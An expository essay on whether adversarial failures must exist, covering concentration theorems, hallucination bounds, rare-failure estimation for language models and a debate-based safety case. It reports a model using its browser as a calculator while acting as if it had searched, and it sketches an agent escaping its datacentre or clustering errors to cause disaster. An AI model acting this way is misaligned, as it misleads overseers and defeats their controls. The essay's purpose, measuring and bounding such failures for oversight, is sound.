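Suppose a model judges loan applications, each described by 10,000 yes-or-no features, and gets 1% of the applications wrong. Assume for now that the features are independent. The defender claims that for 99% of applications, flipping at most 304 features can produce an application that the model gets wrong.

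The proof uses McDiarmid's inequality, which applies to any quantity that depends on n independent features and changes by at most 1 when one feature changes. The probability that such a quantity falls at least b below its average is at most e^(−2b²/n), and the same bound holds for rising at least b above it.

1. Let D be the smallest number of changes that turns an application into a failure. For an application that is already a failure, D is 0.
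2. Flipping one feature changes D by at most 1, because anyone could flip it back and continue as before.
3. Let a be the average of D. A failure lies a below the average, so the share of failures μ is at most e^(−2a²/n). It follows that a is at most √(n/2) × √ln(1/μ).
4. By the same inequality, D exceeds its average by √(n/2) × √ln(1/δ) or more for at most a share δ of applications.
5. All but a share δ of applications are therefore within √(n/2) × (√ln(1/μ) + √ln(1/δ)) changes of a failure.

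With n = 10,000 and μ = δ = 1%, the average distance is at most 152 and the limit in line 5 is 304, or about 3% of the features. If yes and no are equally likely, two random applications differ in about 5,000 features.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) uses McDiarmid's inequality for the first three steps. It also cites a result by Michel Talagrand that gives the conclusion directly, with the same 304 here.

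The distance barely depends on the failure rate. A model that fails on one application in a billion still has a failure within 474 changes of 99% of applications. The number of features matters more. With 100 features the limit is 30 changes, or 30% of the features, and with a million features it is about 3,035, or 0.3%.

The limit is also fairly close to the best possible. If yes and no are equally likely, a model that fails whenever at least 5,117 answers are "yes" fails on about 1% of applications, and 99% of applications are within 233 changes of a failure. The argument gives no limit for a model that never fails.

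### Theorems about spheres and images

In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task in which a model classifies inputs by which of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, they lie on. The inputs are spread evenly over each sphere. If the model's accuracy on the inner sphere is p, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n. Here n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

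For 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, the limit is about 0.10. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart. Errors are farthest from other points, on average, when they form a single round cap, but in 500 dimensions even a cap covering 1% of the sphere extends almost to the equator.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks on this task, and the distances they measured were all close to the limit. Another network made no errors on 20 million random points, but a deliberate search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. An error rate of one in 10 million would allow an average distance of up to about 0.23.

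For a simpler network on the same task, the judge can get a witness from the network's coefficients. The network computes α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀², where the z's are the input's coordinates after a rotation, and classifies the input as "outer sphere" if the total is above 1. It classifies every point correctly if and only if every α lies between 1/1.3², about 0.59, and 1. If α₇ is 1.2, for example, the inner-sphere point with z₇ = 1 and all other coordinates 0 gets a total of 1.2, so the network misclassifies it as "outer sphere".

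After training on a million examples, this network also made no errors on 20 million random points, although most of its coefficients were outside the required range. After training on 50 million examples, all its coefficients were within that range, so the network made no errors on any point and the theorem about nearby errors no longer applied.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody extended the sphere result to every concentrated space. Let α(b) be the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than b from a set containing at least half of all inputs. They proved that if the failure rate is greater than α(b), more than half of the inputs are within b of a failure. Suppose at least half of the inputs were farther than b from every failure. All but a share α(b) of inputs are within b of this half, and failures make up more than α(b), so at least one failure is within b of this half, which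 contradicts the assumption. Because more than half of the inputs are within b of a failure, all but a share α(b₂) are within b + b₂ of one.

Concentration also occurs when features are not independent, as in random orderings of a list, where the positions depend on one another. In many concentrated spaces, if typical distances are scaled to about 1, the distance to a failure shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

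The published formula for these spaces contains a slip that an opponent could exploit. It gives the distance needed to reach nearly all inputs as proportional to √(A + B), where A and B are two logarithms, but the proof requires √A + √B. If A and B are both 1, the formula gives about 1.41 instead of 2.

Other theorems don't require the model to make mistakes. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a generator produces the images from d random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and that moving these numbers by some distance moves the image by at most L times as far. If no label covers more than half of the images, at least 83% of images are within a distance of 2L of one with a different label. After suitable scaling, the typical length of an image, treated as a list of numbers, is at least √(d − 1), so a change of 2L is relatively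 small when d is large and L is not.

This theorem concerns changes of label, so it also applies to a perfect classifier and to people. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if small changes can't fool people, natural images can't come from a very smooth generator with a large d.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, replace the generator with a limit on how tightly a class of images is packed. Let U be the highest density of the class, relative to an even spread over all possible images. Suppose the classifier gives the class's label to at most half of all possible images. A random image from the class is then either misclassified or gets a different label after a change to at most k of its n pixels, with probability at least

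1 − 2U × e^(−k²/n).

An image of 28 by 28 pixels has n = 784. With U = 1, the probability reaches 99% at k = 65. But if each pixel's values in the class are spread evenly over only half of its range, U is 2⁷⁸⁴ and k rises to 656, which is most of the image.

A more recent theorem treats the model as random instead of the data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses the way sets of rotations expand in high dimensions to prove that adversarial examples exist. The result covers a common type of image network with random weights, at any fixed depth and any width. An opponent can object that a deployed network's weights are trained, not random.

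### What the judge can check

In a debate about the loan model, the judge can estimate the failure rate by testing. Suppose the model gets 150 out of 10,000 random applications wrong. If the true rate were below 1%, fewer than one in 50,000 such tests would produce that many errors. The 150 applications are witnesses that the model fails, but nobody has witnesses for the stronger claim that nearly all other applications are within 304 changes of a failure.

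A rough estimate is enough. If the true failure rate is half what the defender states, the limit rises only from 304 to 315 changes.

The opponent can question whether 304 changes are few enough to matter, since they might turn a sound application into one that the bank should refuse. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody count a failure when the model gives the wrong answer for the changed application, even if the right answer for the original was different. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a trivial edit can produce a wrong decision. Fawzi and colleagues likewise note that they limit the numerical size of a change, which is easier to measure than whether people would notice it.

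The opponent's best target is the assumption that inputs are spread out enough. In the loan example, the opponent can name two clearly related features, such as "owns a home" and "has a mortgage", and the judge can check how often they occur together. Such dependence can greatly weaken the conclusion. Suppose the 10,000 features are really 100 independent ones, each recorded 100 times. The argument then guarantees a failure within 30 changes to the independent features, which amounts to 3,000 changes to the full record.

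Shafahi and colleagues describe a similar case with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Replacing every pixel with a block of four identical pixels gives the image four times as many dimensions. But the change needed to fool every possible classifier doubles in length, and so does the image, so the extra dimensions make no real difference. In their experiments, classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, were much easier to fool than classifiers for enlarged MNIST digits with about the same number of dimensions. They attribute this mainly to the greater complexity of the photographs.

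### Measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10

A space can be concentrated without independence, so refuting independence doesn't settle the debate. The defender can instead claim concentration directly, for example that every set containing at least 5% of the images lies close to almost all of them. The opponent can refute this "for all" claim by producing one set of at least that size that doesn't.

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) searched for such sets. For changes limited per pixel, they grouped the most typical images into clusters, put a box around each cluster, and treated everything outside the boxes as a hypothetical failure region. They then measured how many images were in that region or could be moved into it by a permitted change.

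On CIFAR-10, they found a region containing 5.94% of the test images. The share rose to only 18.13% when they included images that could be moved into the region by changing each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. This expansion was smaller on the training images used to choose the region, where the share rose from 5.55% to 13.69%, so a judge should measure it on images that the opponent hasn't seen.

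They also compared regions like this with the best trained models of the time.

| Images and permitted change | Region's share, before and after | Trained model's error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, up to 0.3 per pixel | 1.35%, 8.28% | 1.20%, 10.70% |
| MNIST, total length up to 1.5 | 1.08%, 2.12% | 1.00%, 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, up to 8/255 per pixel | 14.22%, 29.21% | 12.70%, 52.96% |

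In the first row, the model does nearly as well as the measurement shows is possible, but in the other two it fails far more often than concentration can explain.

Later measurements weakened the defender's case further. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) reports that the 18.1% figure for CIFAR-10 could be as low as 6.3%. It concludes that concentration is not an important reason why existing classifiers are vulnerable on these image collections.

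Two of the original papers contain similar evidence. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that contained 1% of the images and lay an average distance of 6.59 from an image. A network they trained had an error rate of 0.7%, but the nearest error was only 1.3 away from an image on average. For CIFAR-10, a theorem by Fawzi and colleagues guarantees that changes of at most 10% of an image's length can alter the labels of a quarter of the images. In practice, changes of about 0.02% were enough for ordinary networks, and 0.2% for one trained to resist such changes.

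Researchers did find failures close to many of these networks' inputs. The defender's conclusion was therefore true of these networks, but the concentration argument did not establish it. A judge who rejects the argument shouldn't conclude that the model is safe.

The defender can reply that the opponent's regions are hypothetical, since nobody knows whether training could produce a model that fails only there. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that standard measurements of concentration give an unrealistic limit because they ignore how the images are labelled. This objection is reasonable, but to use it the defender has to show where real models make their mistakes, which geometry alone can't establish. A recent textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), concludes that the sphere theorem probably doesn't explain adversarial examples in practice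 by itself.

### When robust classifiers can exist

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, started from the observation that people are hard to fool with small changes to images. If the theorems covered natural images, nobody could be. They proved that a classifier can resist small changes only if the data occupy a tiny part of the space. (They call such data "concentrated", which is nearly the opposite of what "concentration of measure" means.)

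Suppose all inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and a classifier stays correct on all but a share δ of them under any change of length up to ε. Then at least one class has all but a share δ of its inputs in a region of volume at most C × e^(−nε), where C is the volume the classifier assigns to that class. For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, e^(−nε) is about 10⁻¹³³.

A robust classifier exists if each class has its own small region and the regions are far enough apart. Small volume alone does not guarantee one, because two classes might occupy the same small region.

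In one of their examples, the inputs lie on a sphere. Half belong to a first class, whose distances from a fixed point are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The other half belong to a second class, spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A classifier that draws the boundary at distance 0.1 makes no mistakes, and changes of length 0.01 can fool it on only about 5% of inputs, almost all of them in the first class. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee here because the first class's density grows without limit towards its centre.

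The existence proof doesn't generally show how to construct the robust classifier. Pal and colleagues also stress that their result doesn't contradict the earlier theorems, which apply to data that are spread out. In a debate, the two sides would therefore argue about whether the data are spread out.

### Language models and facts seen once

Existence arguments about language models use different premises. In 2023, Wolf and colleagues introduced behaviour expectation bounds, which treat a model's behaviour as a mixture of components. If a component that produces bad behaviour has nonzero weight in the mixture and is sufficiently distinguishable from the rest, then there is a prompt that brings out that behaviour. A judge can't observe this mixture in a real model, so an opponent should ask for evidence that such a component exists and is distinguishable enough.

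Kalai and Vempala's argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) starts from something a judge can count. Suppose a model's training data contain 100,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 20,000 of these birthdays appear exactly once. How likely is it that the next such statement, drawn from the same source, gives a birthday that isn't in the data? The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, is

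(number of facts seen exactly once) / (number of statements) = 20,000 / 100,000 = 20%.

This works because a statement picked at random from the 100,000 is new compared with the other 99,999 exactly when its birthday appeared only once, which has a 20% chance. With high probability, the estimate from n statements is within about √(1/n) of the true value, apart from logarithmic factors. For 100,000 statements, √(1/n) is about 0.3 percentage points.

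Now suppose the model is calibrated, which means roughly that the probabilities it gives to groups of statements match how often such statements occur in the world. A model that only repeated birthdays from its training data would not be calibrated, because 20% of the birthdays in new statements are not in those data. A calibrated model therefore has to put about 20% of its probability on statements it hasn't seen. If it can't tell which of these are true, and false ones greatly outnumber true ones, nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements. In outline, the bound is

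rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − error terms.

If the model's miscalibration is 5 percentage points and the error terms are small, at least about 15% of the birthdays it states are false.

One error term depends on how rare true statements are among all the plausible ones. *Innovation* (2026) puts it at roughly Kn/|U|, where |U| is the number of unseen statements and K describes the sparsity of the facts. The bound is uninformative once n exceeds about |U|/K, but Kalai and Vempala also prove a version that avoids this under a further assumption. *Innovation* adds new lower bounds.

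The count of facts seen once suits a debate well. The opponent can attack it by naming a birthday that appears a second time in different words, and the judge can compare the two statements. The count also tolerates large errors. If the defender claims only that the estimate is at least 10%, half of the 20,000 facts could be miscounted without changing the conclusion, so the sensitivity is about 2.

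Calibration is harder to check. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) points out that the miscalibration term depends on the true distribution of facts, which people often can't observe. Its experiments examine how facts seen once, miscalibration and false statements are related, but the strength of the relationship varied so much between models and datasets that the paper draws only qualitative conclusions. An opponent could argue that a particular model is so miscalibrated that the bound no longer guarantees any false statements, for example because the model states only birthdays it has seen often.

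The opponent can also attack Kalai and Vempala's assumption that, given the training data, no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others. The assumption is plausible for birthdays but wrong for sums, because a model that has learned to add can get new sums right. Kalai and Vempala note that there is no statistical reason for models to make false statements about such systematic facts.

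A sequel, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), extends the analysis to models that respond to prompts. It argues that the objectives used in training would lead to errors even if the training data contained none. The argument doesn't depend on next-word prediction or on a particular network design, and it covers models that reason or search for information.

Kalai and Vempala's bound gives a rate, which makes witnesses easy to find. If 15% of a model's statements about birthdays are false, 30 random ones include at least one false statement more than 99% of the time. The sequel reports a real example with another kind of obscure fact, in which three popular language models were asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation and none gave the right title or year. Behaviour expectation bounds guarantee that a prompt that triggers the bad behaviour exists, but not that such prompts are common,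 so a judge who tried prompts at random might never find one.

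## What an overseer can do with existence alone

An overseer who accepts one of these arguments knows that a model fails on some input, but has no such input to examine. Suppose a bank uses an AI assistant to pay invoices, and a debate has established that some invoice would make the assistant pay the wrong account, but nobody knows which one.

The bank can still act on this without knowing what the invoice looks like. It can reject the supplier's claim that the assistant never makes this mistake. It can cap the size of payments, pay testers to look for the invoice, or require a second approval for large transfers.

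Other steps require a specific instance of the mistake. Without one, engineers can't reproduce the mistake, so they can't trace its cause and fix it. If they retrain the assistant, they have no failing invoice to test the new version on, and an argument general enough to cover both versions won't show whether the new one is better. The bank also can't tell its staff which invoices to watch for.

### When certainty changes a decision

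Whether the bank should use the assistant at all depends on three numbers:

expected loss = chance that a failure exists × chance that use meets it × damage.

The second number, the meeting chance, is conditional on the failure existing. Suppose the damage is $1 million and the benefit of a year's use is $10,000.

| Chance that a failure exists | Meeting chance | Expected loss | Benefit minus loss |
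|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 18 | −8 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 20 | −10 |

An existence proof moves the bank from the first row to the second, or from the third to the fourth, and neither move changes the decision. Raising the meeting chance from 0.1% to 2% does change it. If the bank already thought a failure 90% likely, the proof changes the decision only if the meeting chance is between 1% and about 1.1%. The proof matters more if the bank thought a failure only 10% likely, because the expected loss then grows tenfold.

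A proof that a failure exists also affects how the bank should read an unsuccessful search. Suppose the meeting chance is 0.02 and the bank, without a proof, thinks a failure is as likely as not to exist. Testers who would find an existing failure 60% of the time find nothing. The chance that one exists falls from 50% to 29% and the expected loss falls to 5.7, so the bank switches the assistant on. With a proof, the chance stays at 100% and the expected loss at 20, unless the search also gives the bank a reason to lower the meeting chance.

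The search can still be worth paying for. If the testers find the failure and the engineers repair it, the bank gains 10. Otherwise, it leaves the assistant off and gains nothing. A 60% chance of success makes the search worth up to 6, assuming there is only one failure.

A limit on exposure has to remove a larger share of the risk than of the benefit. If the bank sends the assistant half as many invoices, the expected loss falls from 20 to about 10, but the benefit also falls by half, from 10 to 5. A cap on payments might cut the damage from 1,000 to 100, and so the expected loss to 2, while leaving a benefit of 7.

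### The retirement of SHA-1

We can test this reasoning on hash functions, because the pigeonhole principle guarantees that they have collisions even before anyone finds one. SHA-1, a 1995 predecessor of SHA-256, produces 160-bit hashes, so a generic search for a collision takes about 2⁸⁰ evaluations.

In 2005, researchers described an attack that would need less work, though nobody could yet carry it out. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) deprecated SHA-1 in 2011 and, with limited exceptions, disallowed it for digital signatures in 2013. Vumetric's *NIST says you better dump weak SHA-1 ... by 2030* (2022) attributes both steps to the 2005 attack. According to SecurityWeek, the companies that issue website security certificates stopped using SHA-1 in them on 1 January 2017. A month later, researchers at CWI Amsterdam and Google introduced the first practical technique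 for producing collisions, according to Vumetric's *Goodbye SHA-1* (2022).

These restrictions therefore came after the proof that collisions exist but before anyone had found one. The 2005 analysis raised the chance that an attacker would one day have a collision, whose existence was already certain.

NIST (2022) lists policies that follow the same logic. In 2015, it told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for new signatures, time stamps and anything else that requires collisions to be hard to find. It still let them use SHA-1 where collisions do an attacker little good, including in message authentication codes, which use a secret key to show that a message is genuine, and to verify old signatures.

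The witness did add something, since the researchers explained that an attacker could prepare two colliding rental agreements, get someone to sign the one with the lower rent, and obtain a valid signature for the other (The Hacker News, 2022). But SHA-1 remained in use even after this. The same article reports that 2,272 software libraries accredited since January 2018 still supported it, and NIST has given itself until the end of 2030 to finish the transition away from it.

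### A theorem that holds for every system

NIST recommends replacing SHA-1 with SHA-2, the family that includes SHA-256, or SHA-3. The pigeonhole argument shows that these and all other hash functions also have collisions, so an agency can't reject every function that has them and still have one to recommend.

A theorem true of every available system can't help anybody choose between them. If every model has a failure, the first factor in the expected loss is 1 for each, and any difference must come from the other two factors. The theorem can still count against using any of the models if there is an alternative it doesn't cover. The bank might go back to having clerks pay the invoices, though clerks also make mistakes.

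An existence argument becomes more useful when it comes with a bound on one of the following.

- *Number or frequency.* A failure on one invoice in a thousand is a different matter from a failure on one in 2¹²⁸.
- *Location.* If the proof shows that the failure occurs only on invoices in foreign currencies, the bank can send those to a clerk without knowing which of them is the bad one.
- *Search cost.* Researchers can produce collisions for the whole of SHA-1, but nobody has published a feasible way to do so for the whole of SHA-256.

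Lower bounds on two models' error rates don't show which model is more accurate. Suppose the argument from facts seen once shows that at least 15% of model A's statements about birthdays are false, and at least 5% of model B's. B's true rate could still be 30% while A's is 15%. To prefer B, the overseer needs an upper limit for B below the lower limit for A, and existence arguments rarely supply upper limits.

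Measured frequencies can separate models that look alike in ordinary tests. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they always chose the most likely next word. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies such rates by the number of queries to estimate how many failures to expect. It finds that expected failures can differ by an order of magnitude between models with comparable benchmark scores.

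### What testing has not yet reached

Software testers were the first to face the problem of estimating how often a failure occurs when nobody has seen it. In fuzzing, a program generates huge numbers of inputs and runs the software on each. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats this like a biologist's survey, counting each new behaviour, such as a new path through the code, as a new species. The discovery probability is the chance that the next input reveals a new species. It is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a new vulnerability.

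The Good-Turing estimate gives the discovery probability, which is the chance that the next input reveals a new path. If 100 paths have each appeared exactly once in 50 million inputs, this chance is about 2 in a million. That is low for a single input, but the next million inputs could still reveal two new paths on average. A cruder estimate, 1 divided by the number of inputs since the last discovery, can change by orders of magnitude within seconds.

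*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests that certifiers set thresholds for this residual risk and state the conditions under which the figure holds. The estimate covers an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer that is no more efficient, but not one who finds the flaw by reading the source code. Later work has extended the approach to the risk of stopping a test early. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) considers tests that compare a program's resource use, such as running time, across inputs, and extrapolates from the differences observed so far to the largest one possible.

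### Estimating rare outputs without finding one

With access to a model's internals, an overseer may not need to wait for new behaviours to turn up. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on three small language models. In each rare event, the model rated a particular word or word fragment as the most likely to come next, given a random input from one of eight sources. They chose events whose probabilities, measured on 4.3 billion inputs, were between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

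One approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the event more common, then corrects for the change. If an input that triggers the event is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution, each draw of it counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. This works only if the sampling produces some instances of the event.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, estimates an event's probability without needing an input that produces it. Its best version records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and splits each into two parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 recordings into 4.3 billion combinations, and counts how many would produce the event. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts vary independently.

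Importance sampling did better than extrapolation in the experiments, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because it might work where searching for an input is infeasible. In their example, SHA-256, nobody can feasibly find an input with a given hash, but it is easy to estimate how often a random input would have that hash by treating the output as random.

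They also point out that a developer could train a model to lower the estimated probability of a bad output. If the estimate came from extrapolation, the developer could attempt a repair without ever having seen the failure. The developer would then have to rely on the estimate to judge whether the repair had worked, since there would still be no failing input to retest.

The experiments covered only single-word outputs and inputs whose parts were chosen independently, which is far from an agent carrying out a plan. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that on the same models, importance sampling often produced no hits for the rarest events and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. In Parulekar and Liu's tests,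 extrapolation tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest events.

Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps and multiplies their probabilities, so six steps with a 1 in 10 chance each give a probability of 1 in a million. Its estimates were less biased than those from extrapolation but varied more. Which method did better depended on how heavily the scoring penalised underestimates.

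If the judge has certified an existence proof that some input in the distribution triggers the failure, an estimate of exactly zero must be wrong, and the bank shouldn't use it to calculate expected loss.

### Forecasts for models in use

Angell and colleagues estimate how often a chat model gives harmful answers. They adjust the model's activations to make such answers more common, sample from this unsafe version, and reweight the answers to match the original model's probabilities. The estimates agreed with those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights and relies on an AI judge, which can miss harmful answers.

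It can also fail if the unsafe version rarely misbehaves in some of the ways the original does, which *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. Suppose a model fails in one way once in a million runs and in another way once in 100,000. If the unsafe version almost never fails in the second way, most estimates will come out near 1 in a million, about 11 times too low. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and shift effort towards partial answers that look likely to end in the failure.

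These methods estimate how often a model fails on given queries, but a deployed model will also meet queries that nobody has tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a test on 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how likely a bad behaviour is on the riskiest of up to 90,000. For each test query, they measure the probability p that the model responds with that behaviour. They then assume that −ln p for the riskiest 1 in n queries shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold, and fit this pattern to the ten riskiest queries in the test.

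For example, suppose p is about 2 in a billion at the threshold for the riskiest 1 in 100 queries, and 45 in a million for the riskiest 1 in 1,000. Then −ln p has halved from 20 to 10. The forecast halves it again to 5 for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 and to 2.5 for the riskiest 1 in 100,000, where p is about 8%. A test of 1,000 queries would probably have shown no failure.

In Jones and colleagues' main experiment on requests for dangerous instructions, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst case, and 34% were too low. The average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were off by far more than a factor of ten. They drew the test and deployment queries from the same distribution and did not study what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt.

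OpenAI has tested forecasts of how often a new model will misbehave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next response, and measured the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these responses. They then compared these rates with those in actual use. Across three releases, the forecasts were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. For GPT-5.4, the release with the strictest test, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, though they were better for most of the behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

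The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. If the bank's estimated meeting chance of 0.001 were too low by the same factor, the true expected loss would be about 21, and using the assistant would be a mistake.

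Simulation is also likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, expect that events developers never observed will become prominent in deployment because people use the models so much.

### Unseen failures in a safety case

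A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Its four main claims are that training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, that playing well means giving correct answers in all but a small share of cases, that the share of errors stays below a limit ε during use, and that errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

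A proof that the agent makes some mistakes does not refute this argument, which already allows for them. To refute the third claim, an opponent would have to show that the error rate exceeds ε, for example by proving a lower bound above ε.

The fourth claim relies on limiting exposure. The agent works in an offline datacentre that might run for 12 hours before a reset. The sketch assumes that every remaining error does as much harm as it could, so the question is how many bad actions would cause an unacceptable outcome. Suppose ε is 1 in 1,000, the agent takes 500 actions between resets, and a disaster needs three bad actions in the same run. Runs then average at most half an error each. If errors were independent, about 1.4% of runs would contain three or more. But an agent trying to cause harm could group its errors in the same runs, and up to one run in six could then end in disaster without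 the average exceeding half an error.

Proving that something exists without identifying it is more useful against claims that a list is complete. The sketch lists three threats: false research results, malicious code and the agent's escape from the datacentre. It supports the list with a side claim that these cover every relevant way of failing. A proof that another way exists would refute the side claim, even if the proof didn't identify that way. The claim about training, that neither debater could do much better by playing differently, could be refuted similarly. A strategy-stealing argument could show that a much better way to play exists, even if nobody could work out what it was.

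In a high-stakes setting, where one error could cause great harm, a developer might claim that the agent never makes such an error. A certified failure would refute that claim. If the developer claims only that the chance of one is below 1 in a billion, the overseer needs one of the estimates above, along with a statement of which inputs, how many uses and what kind of attacker the estimate covers.

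Such an estimate must also be updated regularly, because in the sketch the developer keeps training the agent while it is in use. A rate measured on last month's version may not hold for this month's. An existence theorem that covers every version still holds after further training, so the developer can plan permanent safeguards around it, such as the offline datacentre and its resets.
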